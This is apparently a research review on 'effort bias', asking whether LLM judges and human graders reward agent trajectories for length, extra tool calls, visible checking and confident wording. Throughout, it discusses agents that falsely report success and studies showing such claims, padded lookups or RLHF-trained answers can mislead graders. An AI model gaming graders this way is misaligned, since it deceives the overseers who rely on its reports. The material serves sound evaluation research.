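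Versions of this method are still in use. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) added terms for length and formatting to the regression that ranks models from human votes. The length term is the difference in length divided by the total length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had the largest effect of the features tested. Arena, which runs the site, later added terms for emoji and sentiment, and it publishes four of its leaderboards with and without the correction. Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with an LLM judge, has a built-in length term. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used that term to compare models whose answers differed greatly in length.

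Corrections for length don't always agree. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) rechecked several AlpacaEval rankings, both by keeping only prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length and by using a regression. The ranking of two Qwen models held for all three judges under both methods. But the judge Haiku preferred Flash-Lite to Flash on the length-matched prompts, while the regression reversed that order.

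*Pinned and Still Unstable* also notes that AlpacaEval's correction changes the overall win rate but none of the individual verdicts. That may be enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a developer who uses the same judge to pick the best of eight runs, because each choice still depends on an uncorrected verdict.

A more serious objection is that the regression uses observational data, as Li and colleagues concede. They give the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better, so the length term may remove some quality along with the bias. They call for randomised trials. The problem is probably worse for agents, because their useful work takes steps. An agent that runs a test, finds a bug and fixes it has a longer run and a better result, and a correction for length would take away some of the credit. A correction for steps alone could also remove too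 little bias, because it would leave intact any preference for runs in which the agent writes "verified" without taking an extra step.

Arena dropped pairwise votes for its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026. It regards the choice of each agent component as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and measures signals such as task success and recovery from tool errors. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that two of these signals favoured agents that made mistakes. One measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so an agent that got things right the first time earned no credit. The other measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, and left out sessions with no failures. In the refund example, both would have credited D's repair and given A nothing. Arena revised the two signals in September and October 2026, and the second now uses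 an LLM judge to decide which commands failed.

### What a convincing test needs

An experiment on effort bias should start from runs with identical results. The safest way to confirm this is to check the final state of the whole environment, because a call that looks harmless may change something. At the refund desk, repeating a lookup changes nothing, but a second escalation would open another case for the staff. The environment should also not change on its own between calls. In a live shop, a second lookup might provide evidence that nobody has changed the order, so it could deserve credit.

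The tool outputs should come from replaying the calls, as in Mohammadi's testbed. If an experimenter writes them by hand, a wrong timestamp or balance might lead the judge to score the padded run lower for reasons unrelated to its length.

Length, the number of calls and visible checking usually rise together, so the experiment has to vary them separately. Four versions of run A would do it:

| Version of run A | Length | Tool calls | Presented as checking |
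|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | 3 | No |
| Extra reasoning that adds nothing | Long | 3 | No |
| Five repeated lookups | Long | 8 | No |
| The same lookups, introduced as verification | Long | 8 | Yes |

In all four versions, the agent refunds $40 and ends with the same reply, and the three long versions have the same number of tokens. The second score minus the first is the effect of length, the third minus the second is the effect of extra calls, and the fourth minus the third is the effect of labeling those calls as verification.

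Pairwise judges need to see every pair in both orders, since position alone could explain all of the English and Hindi errors in *BabelJudge*. They also need to see enough pairs. With 100 independent pairs, a judge with no preference will often pick the padded run anywhere from 40% to 60% of the time, so a rate of 55% would be weak evidence of bias. With 400 pairs, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%.

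Experiments should also vary the amount of padding, for example by adding one, three or ten repeated lookups. A judge might reward one extra lookup as careful work but penalize ten as a loop, so an experiment that averages over the amounts could find no effect.

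## What model graders reward

Most studies of model graders compare runs that differ in more than the work they show, so each result could have other explanations. The evidence also differs between tool calls, length and visible checking.

### Sequences with many calls

Advani claims most directly that judges reward activity for its own sake. The evidence comes from AppWorld, where an agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program then tests what the agent changed. Advani took 200 runs that failed these tests, made up of 100 false successes, in which the agent had written "success", and 100 honest failures, in which it had written "fail".

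Three judges saw each run only as a list of calls, such as "GET_amazon_cart" or "POST_amazon_orders", without the results the calls returned. A GET call reads information, and a POST call usually changes something. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task and how confident they were. Longer records in this format have more calls, so the test can't separate a preference for length from a preference for more calls.

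Advani converts each answer into a failure score, which is high when the judge is confident that the run failed, and summarises the scores with a measure called AUROC:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the false success gets a higher failure score than the honest failure (a tie counts as half)

Suppose two false successes get failure scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and two honest failures get 0.5 and 0.9. The false success scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of run perfectly, and 0.5 means they don't separate them at all. An AUROC below 0.5 means the judge tends to find the false successes more convincing than the honest failures.

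GPT-4o reached the highest value, 0.537, when its prompt stated the task and warned that GET calls alone can't complete a task that requires a change. Without that guidance, it scored 0.394. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell instead, from 0.368 on the bare list to 0.289 when it also saw the task and 0.274 with the warning added. Llama 3.3 fell from 0.505 to 0.384. Advani concludes that judges treat longer and more complex sequences as evidence of completion, whether or not any call changed anything.

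The figures support a narrower conclusion. All 200 runs had failed, so the right answer was "not completed" every time. A perfect judge that was equally sure about every run would produce only ties and have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. GPT-4o's 0.537 is therefore not a bad result, and with 100 runs of each kind it is too close to 0.5 to mean much. A falling AUROC also doesn't necessarily mean that a judge has become less accurate. If the extra guidance helped Sonnet recognise more of the honest failures as failures and left its other verdicts unchanged, its accuracy would have risen while its AUROC fell.

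Sonnet's low scores show that it found the false successes more convincing. At an AUROC of 0.274, it gave the false success the lower failure score in about 73% of pairs, with ties split evenly. A preference for longer lists of calls could explain this, but the call counts only partly fit that explanation. False successes averaged 23 calls on the easiest tasks, compared with 37 for honest failures, and 51 on the hardest, compared with 34. A judge that simply favoured longer lists would therefore prefer the honest failures on easy tasks and the false successes on hard ones. Advani reports the AUROC only for all the tasks together, so the figures can't confirm or rule out that pattern.

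Another explanation is that honest failures contain visible signs of trouble. Advani trained a simple classifier to tell honest failures from false successes and examined which patterns it relied on. By far the strongest sign of an honest failure was an agent that reported its status and then started work again. Another was placing an Amazon order two or three times in a row. False successes contained repeated reads, such as fetching a payment history several times. A judge that took repeated orders as a sign of trouble would give honest failures higher failure scores, and would have good reason to penalise visible effort in this way.

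The best support for Advani's interpretation is GPT-4o's response to the guidance. Its preference for false successes disappeared when it was told that reading changes nothing, which suggests that it had been giving credit for reading. But the same guidance did not help Sonnet or Llama. Neither the main results nor the appendices test length directly, although it would be easy to add repeated GET calls to the same 200 lists and rerun the judges.

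### Needless calls and futile retries

Wang and colleagues studied how judges treat tool calls that plainly add nothing. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of runs, and in 275 of them the agent's tools generally can't help with the request. In one, a parent asks whether to leave early for soccer practice because of an approaching storm, and the agent can only search for wallpapers. A good agent would answer directly or admit that it can't check the weather. On requests like this, Wang and colleagues observed that judges preferred needless calls. They named this preference Effort Bias and attribute it to a learned assumption that "more tool usage equals more helpfulness".

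To build the pairs, the researchers had several models attempt the same request with the same tools, which produced 70% of the runs. They made the rest by damaging existing runs, either with small edits to the agent's text or with rules that inserted a fault such as an unnecessary call. A panel of LLM judges scored every run from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one. Another judge then compared the two directly, and the pair stayed in the benchmark only if that judge agreed with the panel.

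The 275 pairs were closely matched in length. The better runs averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse runs 1,358, including about 1,000 tokens of tool descriptions that both share. If judges prefer needless calls in pairs like these, they are probably responding to the calls rather than to length.

Two people independently chose the better run in 80 of the 275 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for pairs about recovering from errors and 0.71 for planning tasks. So people can apply the benchmark's criteria consistently. But these figures measure only the two people's agreement with each other, not with the benchmark's own labels, which came from language models.

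Twelve LLM judges picked the better run in 50% to 76% of the 275 pairs. The small Llama-3.2-8B scored lowest, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, and GPT-5 scored 70%. Most of the errors may have nothing to do with the Effort Bias, because the most common fault in the worse runs was a claim to have used a tool that the agent never called. A judge that believes such a claim is accepting an overclaim rather than rewarding an extra call.

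In the wallpaper example, neither agent calls a tool. Both wrongly offer to look up the weather by other means, and the worse one also asks which weather site the parent prefers, which implies that it can browse the web. A judge could easily get this pair wrong without any preference for tool calls.

Wang and colleagues diagnose Effort Bias qualitatively and give no rate for it in the main text or the appendices. Measuring a rate would require pairs in which one run answers directly and the other makes a needless tool call, and a count of how often judges prefer the run with the call. Their scoring form includes a flag for unnecessary tool use, so they could probably identify such pairs.

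If the diagnosis relies on judges' written reasons, any faults in those reasons also affect the diagnosis. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of judges' criticisms of agents. Three data scientists reviewed errors that LLM judges had flagged in 225 customer-service and coding runs. They agreed with the strongest judge about where the error was roughly 88% of the time, but accepted its reasoning only about 65% of the time. The reviewers saw only runs in which a judge had flagged something, so the study can't show which faults the judges missed.

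Other parts of Plan-RewardBench contain more of the wasted calls that matter for run B:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Dominant faults in the worse run | Average tokens, better and worse run | Median accuracy of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools don't help | 275 | Claims to have used a tool it never called | 1,363 and 1,358 | 60% |
| Recovery from errors | 361 | Repeats a failed call unchanged | 4,545 and 4,462 | 68% |
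| Easy planning, one request | 144 | Redundant calls or unfinished work | 1,186 and 1,247 | 80% |

The medians are for the same twelve judges. The dominant faults for planning are for all the planning pairs, including the easy ones.

These figures are inconsistent with a strong general preference for tool calls. The judges did best on the easy planning pairs, where redundant calls were probably among the most common faults and the worse runs were slightly longer. In one example from these pairs, the panel marked an agent down because it added 5, 10 and 15, reported the total of 30, and later called the same tool to add them again. But the judges' instructions for planning tasks list redundant calls as a fault, so this accuracy shows how judges perform when told to look for waste. They may respond differently to a prompt that doesn't mention it.

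The recovery pairs give better evidence for the bias, since judges tended to reward even a blind retry, an exact repeat of a failed call. In one pair, an agent draws a rectangle and gets an error because it left a value out of the colour setting. The better run adds the missing value and tries again. The worse run fixes its own drawing error, but then gets back an image file with no data and repeats exactly the same request, with the same result. A grader should rate fixing the cause above repeating the request, though one repeat could be reasonable if the fault might be temporary. Most of the worse runs included a blind retry, so many of the judges' errors on these pairs probably involved one, but a judge may still have preferred the worse run for some other reason.

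Wang and colleagues noticed a related fault in planning tasks. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often gave credit for carrying out the original plan. They suggest that judges reward completed calls even when those calls no longer matter. This would be more harmful than rewarding B's repeated lookups, because the agent has done real work towards a result that the user no longer wants. The judges might equally have missed the change of request. Unlike a judge that rewards completed calls, a judge that missed the change would favour the old plan even when the run that followed it made fewer calls.

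Despite these faults, some judges were useful for selecting runs. Wang and colleagues had judges pick the best of four attempts at each task in a tool-calling benchmark, then scored the picks with the benchmark's official grader. Random picks scored 49.3, and perfect picks would have scored 61.5. Picks by Qwen-Plus, the best judge overall on Plan-RewardBench, scored 55.1, achieving almost half of the possible gain. Picks by Llama-3.2-8B scored 49.4, no better than chance. Any bias Qwen-Plus has toward needless calls was too weak to cancel out its accuracy on these tasks.

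### Long runs

The most useful figures on length itself come from Andrade and colleagues, who mainly study leniency, which they call agreement bias. They collected about 1,300 runs on the benchmarks VisualWebArena, which simulates shopping, classified-advertisement and forum websites, and OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer. The benchmarks' own programs determined which runs had succeeded, after the researchers had corrected errors in the VisualWebArena programs. The judges saw screenshots and the agents' actions, but not the agents' commentary.

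Across 14 models, the judges passed between 80% and 96% of the successful runs. They caught a smaller share of the failures, from 34% for Gemini 2.5 Lite to 78% for GPT-5. The judges kept passing too many runs across 28 versions of the scoring instructions, and taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model didn't fix this.

The researchers then split the results by the length of the run, averaging over three judges (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5):

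| Benchmark and number of steps | Runs that succeeded | Failures that judges passed | Successes that judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 1–5 | 57% | 60% | 9% |
| VisualWebArena, 6–19 | 36% | 54% | 12% |
| VisualWebArena, over 20 | 17% | 35% | 36% |
| OSWorld, 1–10 | 54% | 59% | 3% |
| OSWorld, 11–20 | 20% | 51% | 3% |
| OSWorld, 21–30 | 16% | 37% | 11% |
| OSWorld, over 30 | 2% | 11% | 33% |

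As trajectories got longer, the judges wrongly passed a smaller share of failures and wrongly rejected a larger share of successes, the opposite of what would happen if they gave extra credit for length. On OSWorld, they wrongly passed 59% of the shortest failures but only 11% of the longest.

The figures for rejected successes are weaker evidence than those for failures because they are based on far fewer runs. Only about 3 of the OSWorld runs with more than 30 steps succeeded, so the 33% in the last row is one run. The last row for VisualWebArena is based on about 11 successful runs. The figure for failures in the longest OSWorld group is based on over 140 runs.

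Andrade and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of failure. An agent that takes more than 30 steps has often strayed from the task, for example by opening one irrelevant application after another or deleting files, which a judge can easily see. Their other results fit this explanation. Gemini 2.0 caught 42% of the failures of an agent built on GPT-4o, but only 28% of those of a better-performing agent built on Gemini 2.5, presumably because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

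This explanation also limits what the table can show about effort bias. Suppose judges would pass 5% of the long failures regardless of length, and extra credit for length led them to pass another 6%. The total would match the 11% in the last row, and the table wouldn't reveal the bias. The table makes a large, general preference for more steps unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one, or one that applies only when the extra steps look sensible. B's lookups look much more sensible than opening irrelevant applications.

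Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench collapsed above 32,000 tokens, but this is not evidence of a preference for long runs. The judges that compared two runs at once had the steepest fall, probably because they had to read both runs together, while reward models that scored each run alone declined more smoothly. A judge with a fixed preference for the longer run would instead lose accuracy on all pairs whose worse run was longer, including the short pairs.

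The collapse is probably also based on few pairs, since the longest single input in the benchmark has under 30,000 tokens and only pairs of very long runs can total more than 32,000. The result is less dramatic when pairs are sorted by number of turns. LLM judges were right on 65.8% of pairs with more than 30 turns, compared with 60.2% of pairs with 1 to 5 turns. Reward models dropped to 52.0% on the longest pairs. None of these figures shows whether the graders chose the longer run when they were wrong.

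### Confident endings

A run can also look finished because of what the agent says at the end. Advani studied this on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using about 300 runs split roughly equally between false successes, real successes and honest failures. Five judges graded the runs under several kinds of instruction. Comparing false with real successes is a fair test here because the right verdict differs between the two groups.

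The judges did badly, with a best AUROC of 0.640 from Sonnet 4.5. Telling them to check five criteria or go through the run turn by turn made little difference. Sonnet reached only 0.632 even when its prompt included the full task specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken. A lack of information about what the customer needed therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' poor performance.

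Advani also compares the best judge with a simple classifier based on word frequencies. If each could flag 10% of the runs for human review, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. These percentages aren't fully comparable, because false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs but only 7% of the classifier's, going by the reported precision figures. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs would find only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of runs in this way, and the classifier's is still clearly higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

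Advani argues that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges' average failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with wording such as "successfully" or "has been processed" than for runs whose agent admitted a problem.

Some of the gap is justified. An agent that says it can't issue a refund and hands the customer to a person has usually not completed the task, so a judge is right to give the run a high failure score. Comparing only failed runs doesn't solve this, because an admission of failure is still good evidence and a confident claim of success is still misleading. The comparison shows that judges believe what agents say about their own success, but not how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the rest of the run.

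A small experiment in Advani's appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to confidently announce success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully". Advani then tested GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 as judges on the 45 runs whose original message explicitly admitted failure. Each judge's verdict changed on 11 of these runs (24%).

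With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 39%. Still, the work and the result were identical in each pair, so the new message must have caused most of the changes. For run C, this means a false announcement can sometimes turn a fail into a pass even when the judge can see the record of calls. This matches Mohammadi's finding that a judge may not compare the agent's claims with its record.

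Advani also cut the closing message from every run. Four of the five judges became better at separating false from real successes, but by no more than 0.076 in AUROC, and DeepSeek-R1 became slightly worse. This suggests that confident endings were not the main reason for the judges' errors. The judges were probably also failing to work out from the calls whether the agent had made the change that the customer wanted.

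These tests cover only claims of success. The rewriting prompt asked for a confident report that the action was complete, not for claims of effort such as "I double-checked the amount". A judge that believes claims of success might well believe claims of checking too, but Advani's experiment doesn't test this.

### Visible checks

The closest evidence on visible checking comes from a method for making judges less lenient. In self-grounded verification, which Andrade and colleagues introduce, the judge works in two steps:

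1. It sees the task and the opening screenshot, but not what the agent did, and describes how someone would normally complete such a task.
2. It then reads the run and grades it with its own description to hand.

Having the judge write its description before it sees the agent's approach is meant to give it a more independent standard. The description helped much only when it was a separate step. On VisualWebArena, the judge caught 47% of failures without a description, 49% when a single prompt asked for the description and the verdict together, and 71% when the steps were separate. Andrade and colleagues found that in the combined version the description tended to fit whatever the agent had done. Giving the judge a web search tool instead did not help.

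The method made every judge tested less lenient. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 76% of the failures, up from 55%, and its overall accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. GPT-5, already the most accurate judge, improved from 81% to 86%. Accuracy rose at every run length. On VisualWebArena, it rose by 5 percentage points for the shortest runs and 17 for the longest.

The stricter judges also rejected more runs that had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate on successful runs fell from 94% to 88%. In some of the rejected runs, the agent had skipped a check. In one task, a user asks the agent to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, and the agent buys the first search result. The benchmark's program accepts the purchase, but the two-step judge rejects it because the agent never confirmed that the item was the cheapest.

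This rejection is defensible. Sorting the results by price would have given the judge a reason to believe the agent had bought the right item. Without that step, the agent might have been lucky, so asking for it isn't effort bias.

The judge's decisions are harder to defend in another case. An agent clicked on the first visible option and gave an answer that the program accepted. The judge rejected the answer because the agent hadn't searched for the product. The agent searched and gave the same answer, and the judge rejected it again because the agent hadn't opened the item's page. Andrade and colleagues consider opening the page arguably unnecessary, since the information was already on the screen. The agent opened it anyway and gave the same answer a third time. If the page added nothing, the judge was withholding approval until the agent made an unnecessary check, which is effort bias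 in the sense used here. But this is a single case, and the researchers chose it as an illustration.

They present it partly as a strength, because the demands made the agent work in a way that would also succeed on harder tasks. An agent that searches before it answers will do better than one that clicks on the first option, even if both are right this time. This is a good argument for demanding the search, but a much weaker one for demanding that the agent open a page that contained nothing new to it.

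Their experiments also show how often such demands could have mattered. A judge reviewed the agent's work whenever it tried to finish a VisualWebArena task and sent it back with comments if necessary. The agent completed 45% of the tasks without a judge, 46% with an ordinary judge, and 54% with the two-step judge, though this last setup used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. The judge sent back a run that had already succeeded in 7.4% of the tasks. It rejected some of these runs for other reasons, so it demanded needless checks of correct runs in at most that share of tasks.

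In most of these cases the agent did extra work and still succeeded. In 0.8% of all tasks, a success turned into a failure. In one example of the harm a strict judge can do, the user would have accepted an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent had already found one, but the judge required the cheapest item across both states. The agent couldn't find its way back to the Ohio listings to compare prices and ran out of steps.

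## What human graders reward

People tend to value a thing more when they believe more work went into it, an effect psychologists call the effort heuristic. Most of the evidence comes from studies of poems, paintings and travel websites. No published experiment seems to have asked people to grade full agent trajectories that reach the same result with different amounts of padding, so any estimate of effort bias in human graders has to be inferred from similar cases.

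### The effort heuristic

In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) gave people different accounts of how long the same objects had taken to make, then asked them to judge the objects. In the first of three experiments, participants who heard that a poet had spent 18 hours on a poem rated it higher, and thought it was worth more money, than those who heard it had taken 4 hours.

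The second experiment used two paintings by the same artist. Half the participants heard that one had taken 4 hours and the other 26, and the rest heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they believed had taken longer. The stated time swayed self-described art experts about as much as novices, so expertise may not protect a grader from this bias.

The third experiment is the closest to grading an agent. Participants rated a piece of medieval armour from a sharp or blurred photograph, after hearing that the smith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on it. They gave higher ratings when they heard the longer time, especially if the photograph was blurred. If this carries over to grading agents, effort bias should be strongest when the grader can't easily tell how good the result is, for example when judging a market survey or when unable to look inside the shop's database.

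*"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first two experiments. The finding on paintings held up. The finding on the poem failed in one online sample, and a revised attempt in another gave mixed results. The paper did not repeat the armour experiment, so the claim that matters most for agents still depends on the original study. Effort may even count against some kinds of work. *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) reports an "effort-derogation effect" in a study of drawings from a test of everyday creativity.

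### The labour illusion

Participants in those experiments only heard about the effort, whereas Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, let people watch it. They built a copy of a travel website that always returned the same flights at the same prices, and had 266 people search it. Some got the results at once, and the others waited 10 to 60 seconds with either a plain progress bar or a changing display of the sites being searched and the fares found so far.

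People who watched the search rated the service 5.36 on average on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, but people who watched the search gave higher ratings at every wait length.

In a second experiment, 118 people used two such sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. The results were again identical:

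| Length of wait | Chose the slow site when it showed its work | Chose the slow site when it showed only a bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Two further experiments tested whether people were responding to the amount of work or to seeing it done. In one, some participants read a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar on screen. On average, they guessed that it had searched 53 sites, while people who watched the search guessed 28. Yet those who watched the search rated the service's value higher (5.13 against 4.49).

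In the other experiment, the service searched either 3 sites or 36. Showing the search raised the average rating from 4.46 to 4.89, whereas searching twelve times as many sites had no significant effect. But with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Among people who watched the search, the average was 4.65 for 3 sites and 5.16 for 36. The outcomes also weren't quite the same, since both searches found the same best flight but the larger one returned 433 flights instead of 15.

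If graders of agents respond the same way, B may score only slightly higher than A. A's record already shows three sensible calls, which could earn most of the credit available for visible work. The gap would be larger between an agent that shows its work and one that doesn't.

The last experiment, on a made-up dating site, found a case in which visible work backfires. All 280 participants received a match with the same compatibility score, but the photograph was attractive, average or unattractive. These were the ratings after a 15-second wait, with the instant service for comparison:

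| Photograph | Work shown | Only a bar | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 4.06 | 3.05 | 3.34 |
| Unattractive | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.24 |

Visible work raised the rating of a good outcome and lowered the rating of a bad one. The effect of the eight lookups in run C could therefore depend on whether the grader believes the false report of a refund. The lookups may raise the rating from a grader who believes it, but lower the rating from one who checks the database and finds no refund.

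Studies of real services are harder to interpret. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay found in food-service experiments that customers reported 17.3% higher quality when they and the staff could see each other. But the staff also worked faster and may have worked better, so some of the increase could be an accurate response to better food.

### Waiting and visible reasoning in chatbots

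Chatbots usually show an answer word by word as the model writes it, which seems to affect how people judge the answer. The best evidence comes from compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture where visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt. From March 2026, when a model had already answered a prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer or showed the stored one all at once.

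Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, compared votes on 265 texts, each shown both gradually and all at once. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version incorrect, superficial or incomplete more often.

This looks like the labour illusion, but it may instead be that gradually appearing text is easier to follow, and that a block appearing at once looks like a stock answer. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations. The finding applies more directly to live use than to offline grading, because an annotator who opens a stored trajectory doesn't watch the agent produce it.

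Voters did not detectably favor answers that took longer to arrive. In 324,029 conversations on the same site, congestion at the companies that host the models delayed some answers for reasons unrelated to their content. The estimates rule out a gain in win rate of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated answers as less thoughtful and less useful when the first word appeared after 2 seconds than when it appeared after 9 or 20. In this laboratory study, 240 people used GPT-4o, by then an old model, for writing or advice, and the rest of each answer followed at a fixed speed. Participants often took the delay as a sign that the model was deliberating, though some who waited a long time became frustrated or doubted the model's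 reliability.

The two results may be compatible. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, when a user has nothing to look at and can imagine the model thinking. Each participant also saw only one speed, so none could compare slow answers with fast ones. The credit users gave for slowness also had a limit, since ratings after 9 and 20 seconds did not differ.

When a chatbot displayed its thinking, participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026) commonly described its thinking time as a form of effort. Those who used a version that acted as an expert said the display made them trust its suggestions more. These are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a change in participants' choices.

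*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) measured choices, and it varied how much reasoning people saw. Participants made decisions with advice from an AI. In the second phase, they learned that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information:

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, first phase | Agreed with the AI, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
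| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Showing some reasoning raised agreement by a few points, and showing a lot raised it no more than showing a little. Agreement isn't a grade, and reasoning can contain good grounds for agreeing, so this result doesn't isolate effort bias. It is consistent with the results from the travel site and the French votes, where seeing the work mattered but seeing more of it, or waiting longer for it, had little or no detectable benefit.

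### Citations, confidence and missed errors

The number of citations in an answer may be an exception. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with chatbots that search the web, and about 12,000 votes. Voters favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims they were cited for.

Like the word "verified" in run C, a citation of this kind suggests that the system did some checking, and the reader has to open the page to find out whether it did. But the votes are observational. Answers with more citations may also be longer or cover more ground, so part of the preference could have other causes.

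Confident wording can also hide errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) prompted language models to give more or less assertive answers and asked people to mark the mistakes. Annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. Assertiveness is different from visible effort, but "I double-checked the amount" is both assertive and a claim about work, so it could benefit from both tendencies.

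*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people accept wrong answers from a model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. RLHF did not make the models more accurate, but it raised the rate at which participants accepted wrong answers by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming problems.

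Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so their error rates no longer apply to current agents. But a human grader with ten minutes to check an unfamiliar program still has to rely partly on whether the work looks right, and current agents produce far more work to check.

### Experts grading whole runs

*AgentRewardBench* has the largest set of expert judgments described so far. Its experts reviewed 1,302 web-browsing runs by agents built on four models and answered separate yes-or-no questions about success, side effects and loops, giving 3,906 answers in all. Separate questions let a grader record pointless repetition directly. With a single overall score, B's five extra lookups could raise or lower the number, and nobody could tell afterwards which had happened. Here, B could count as a success that also contains a loop. An agent that bought the requested product along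 with several irrelevant ones would be marked for side effects, whatever the experts decided about success.

Separate questions don't guarantee independent answers, though. An expert may be more likely to accept an agent's final answer after watching it search patiently for thirty steps, or to reject it after watching it click a disabled button ten times. To detect either effect, experts would have to grade the same run with and without the extra steps, and the benchmark contains no such pairs. The question about repetition also covers only loops, so it excludes a pointless check that appears once or a series of different but useless searches.

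A second annotator relabelled one agent's runs on one of the five sets of tasks, and the two success labels agreed 89.3% of the time. This shows the experts applied the question consistently, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias, because two people who both favour visible effort would also agree. The human audit of Plan-RewardBench has the same limitation.

The benchmarks' own grading programs passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, and the experts rejected about 16% of the runs that the programs passed. *AgentRewardBench* attributes the gap mainly to rigid rules that miss valid solutions, such as a suitable product that the rule doesn't list. That is probably right for many runs, but some of the gap could be expert error. To look for effort bias in those errors, one could test whether the runs that only the experts passed contain more visible checking than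 other runs. Someone would then have to inspect the environment to see which verdicts were right, since neither the experts nor the programs are reliable enough to decide that.

Such labels are hard for a model to reproduce. *AgentRewardBench* asked LLM judges the same three questions, including GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. When given the agent's reasoning and actions but not the final web page, GPT-4o mini identified 59% of the runs that the experts had marked as repetitive. When also given the final page, as a screenshot and as structured text, it identified only 17%. Perhaps adding the page made its answers depend more on the outcome and less on the steps.

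### Whether long records put graders off

Trajectories take so long to read that experts might resent long ones and mark them down. Human graders would then be biased against length, and results from chatbots would predict their grades poorly.

Reviewing agent runs does take a long time. Pisupati and colleagues report that their reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each customer-service run and 30 minutes on each coding run, although they reviewed only the steps a judge had flagged. They also cite earlier work in which annotating a single run on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, took about two hours. An experienced engineer would need roughly one hour to do the task itself.

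But people can dislike a delay without lowering the grade. On the French site, each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question but did not detectably change their votes. Paid annotators might react to delays by quitting the project or hurrying through the next run.

Longer written answers also take more time to read, but people don't seem to penalize them for it. Li and colleagues found that, of the style features they tested, length had the largest effect on Chatbot Arena's human votes, and the annotators in *JudgmentBench* chose the better output much less often when it was the shorter one. However, these readers were judging single pieces of writing, and people who are happy to read an extra paragraph may be less willing to review an extra hour of screenshots.

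Graders may also skim a long record, which would have the opposite effect on the grade. A grader who skims sees many steps, several of them labelled as checks, but may not notice that five are the same lookup. Skimming also makes the result harder to judge, and people in the armour experiment relied most on effort when the result was hard to judge. Long records might therefore strengthen effort bias in hurried graders and weaken it in patient ones.

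The kind of padding probably matters as well. Graders notice when an obvious loop wastes their time, and *AgentRewardBench* told its experts to look for loops. Redundancy that resembles ordinary care is easier to miss. Graders may therefore penalise an agent that clicks a dead button twenty times but give credit to one that confirms the order number twice. An experiment could test this by padding the same runs in both ways and recording how long each grader spends reading. Graders who read everything should give the padded runs lower marks if resentment has the stronger effect, and graders who read least should give them higher marks if skimming does.

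### How human preferences reach a reward model

A reward model can pick up whatever tendencies human graders have. The usual method starts with pairs of runs and a record of which one a person preferred. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible under a formula like this:

probability that people prefer run 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of run 1 − score of run 2))

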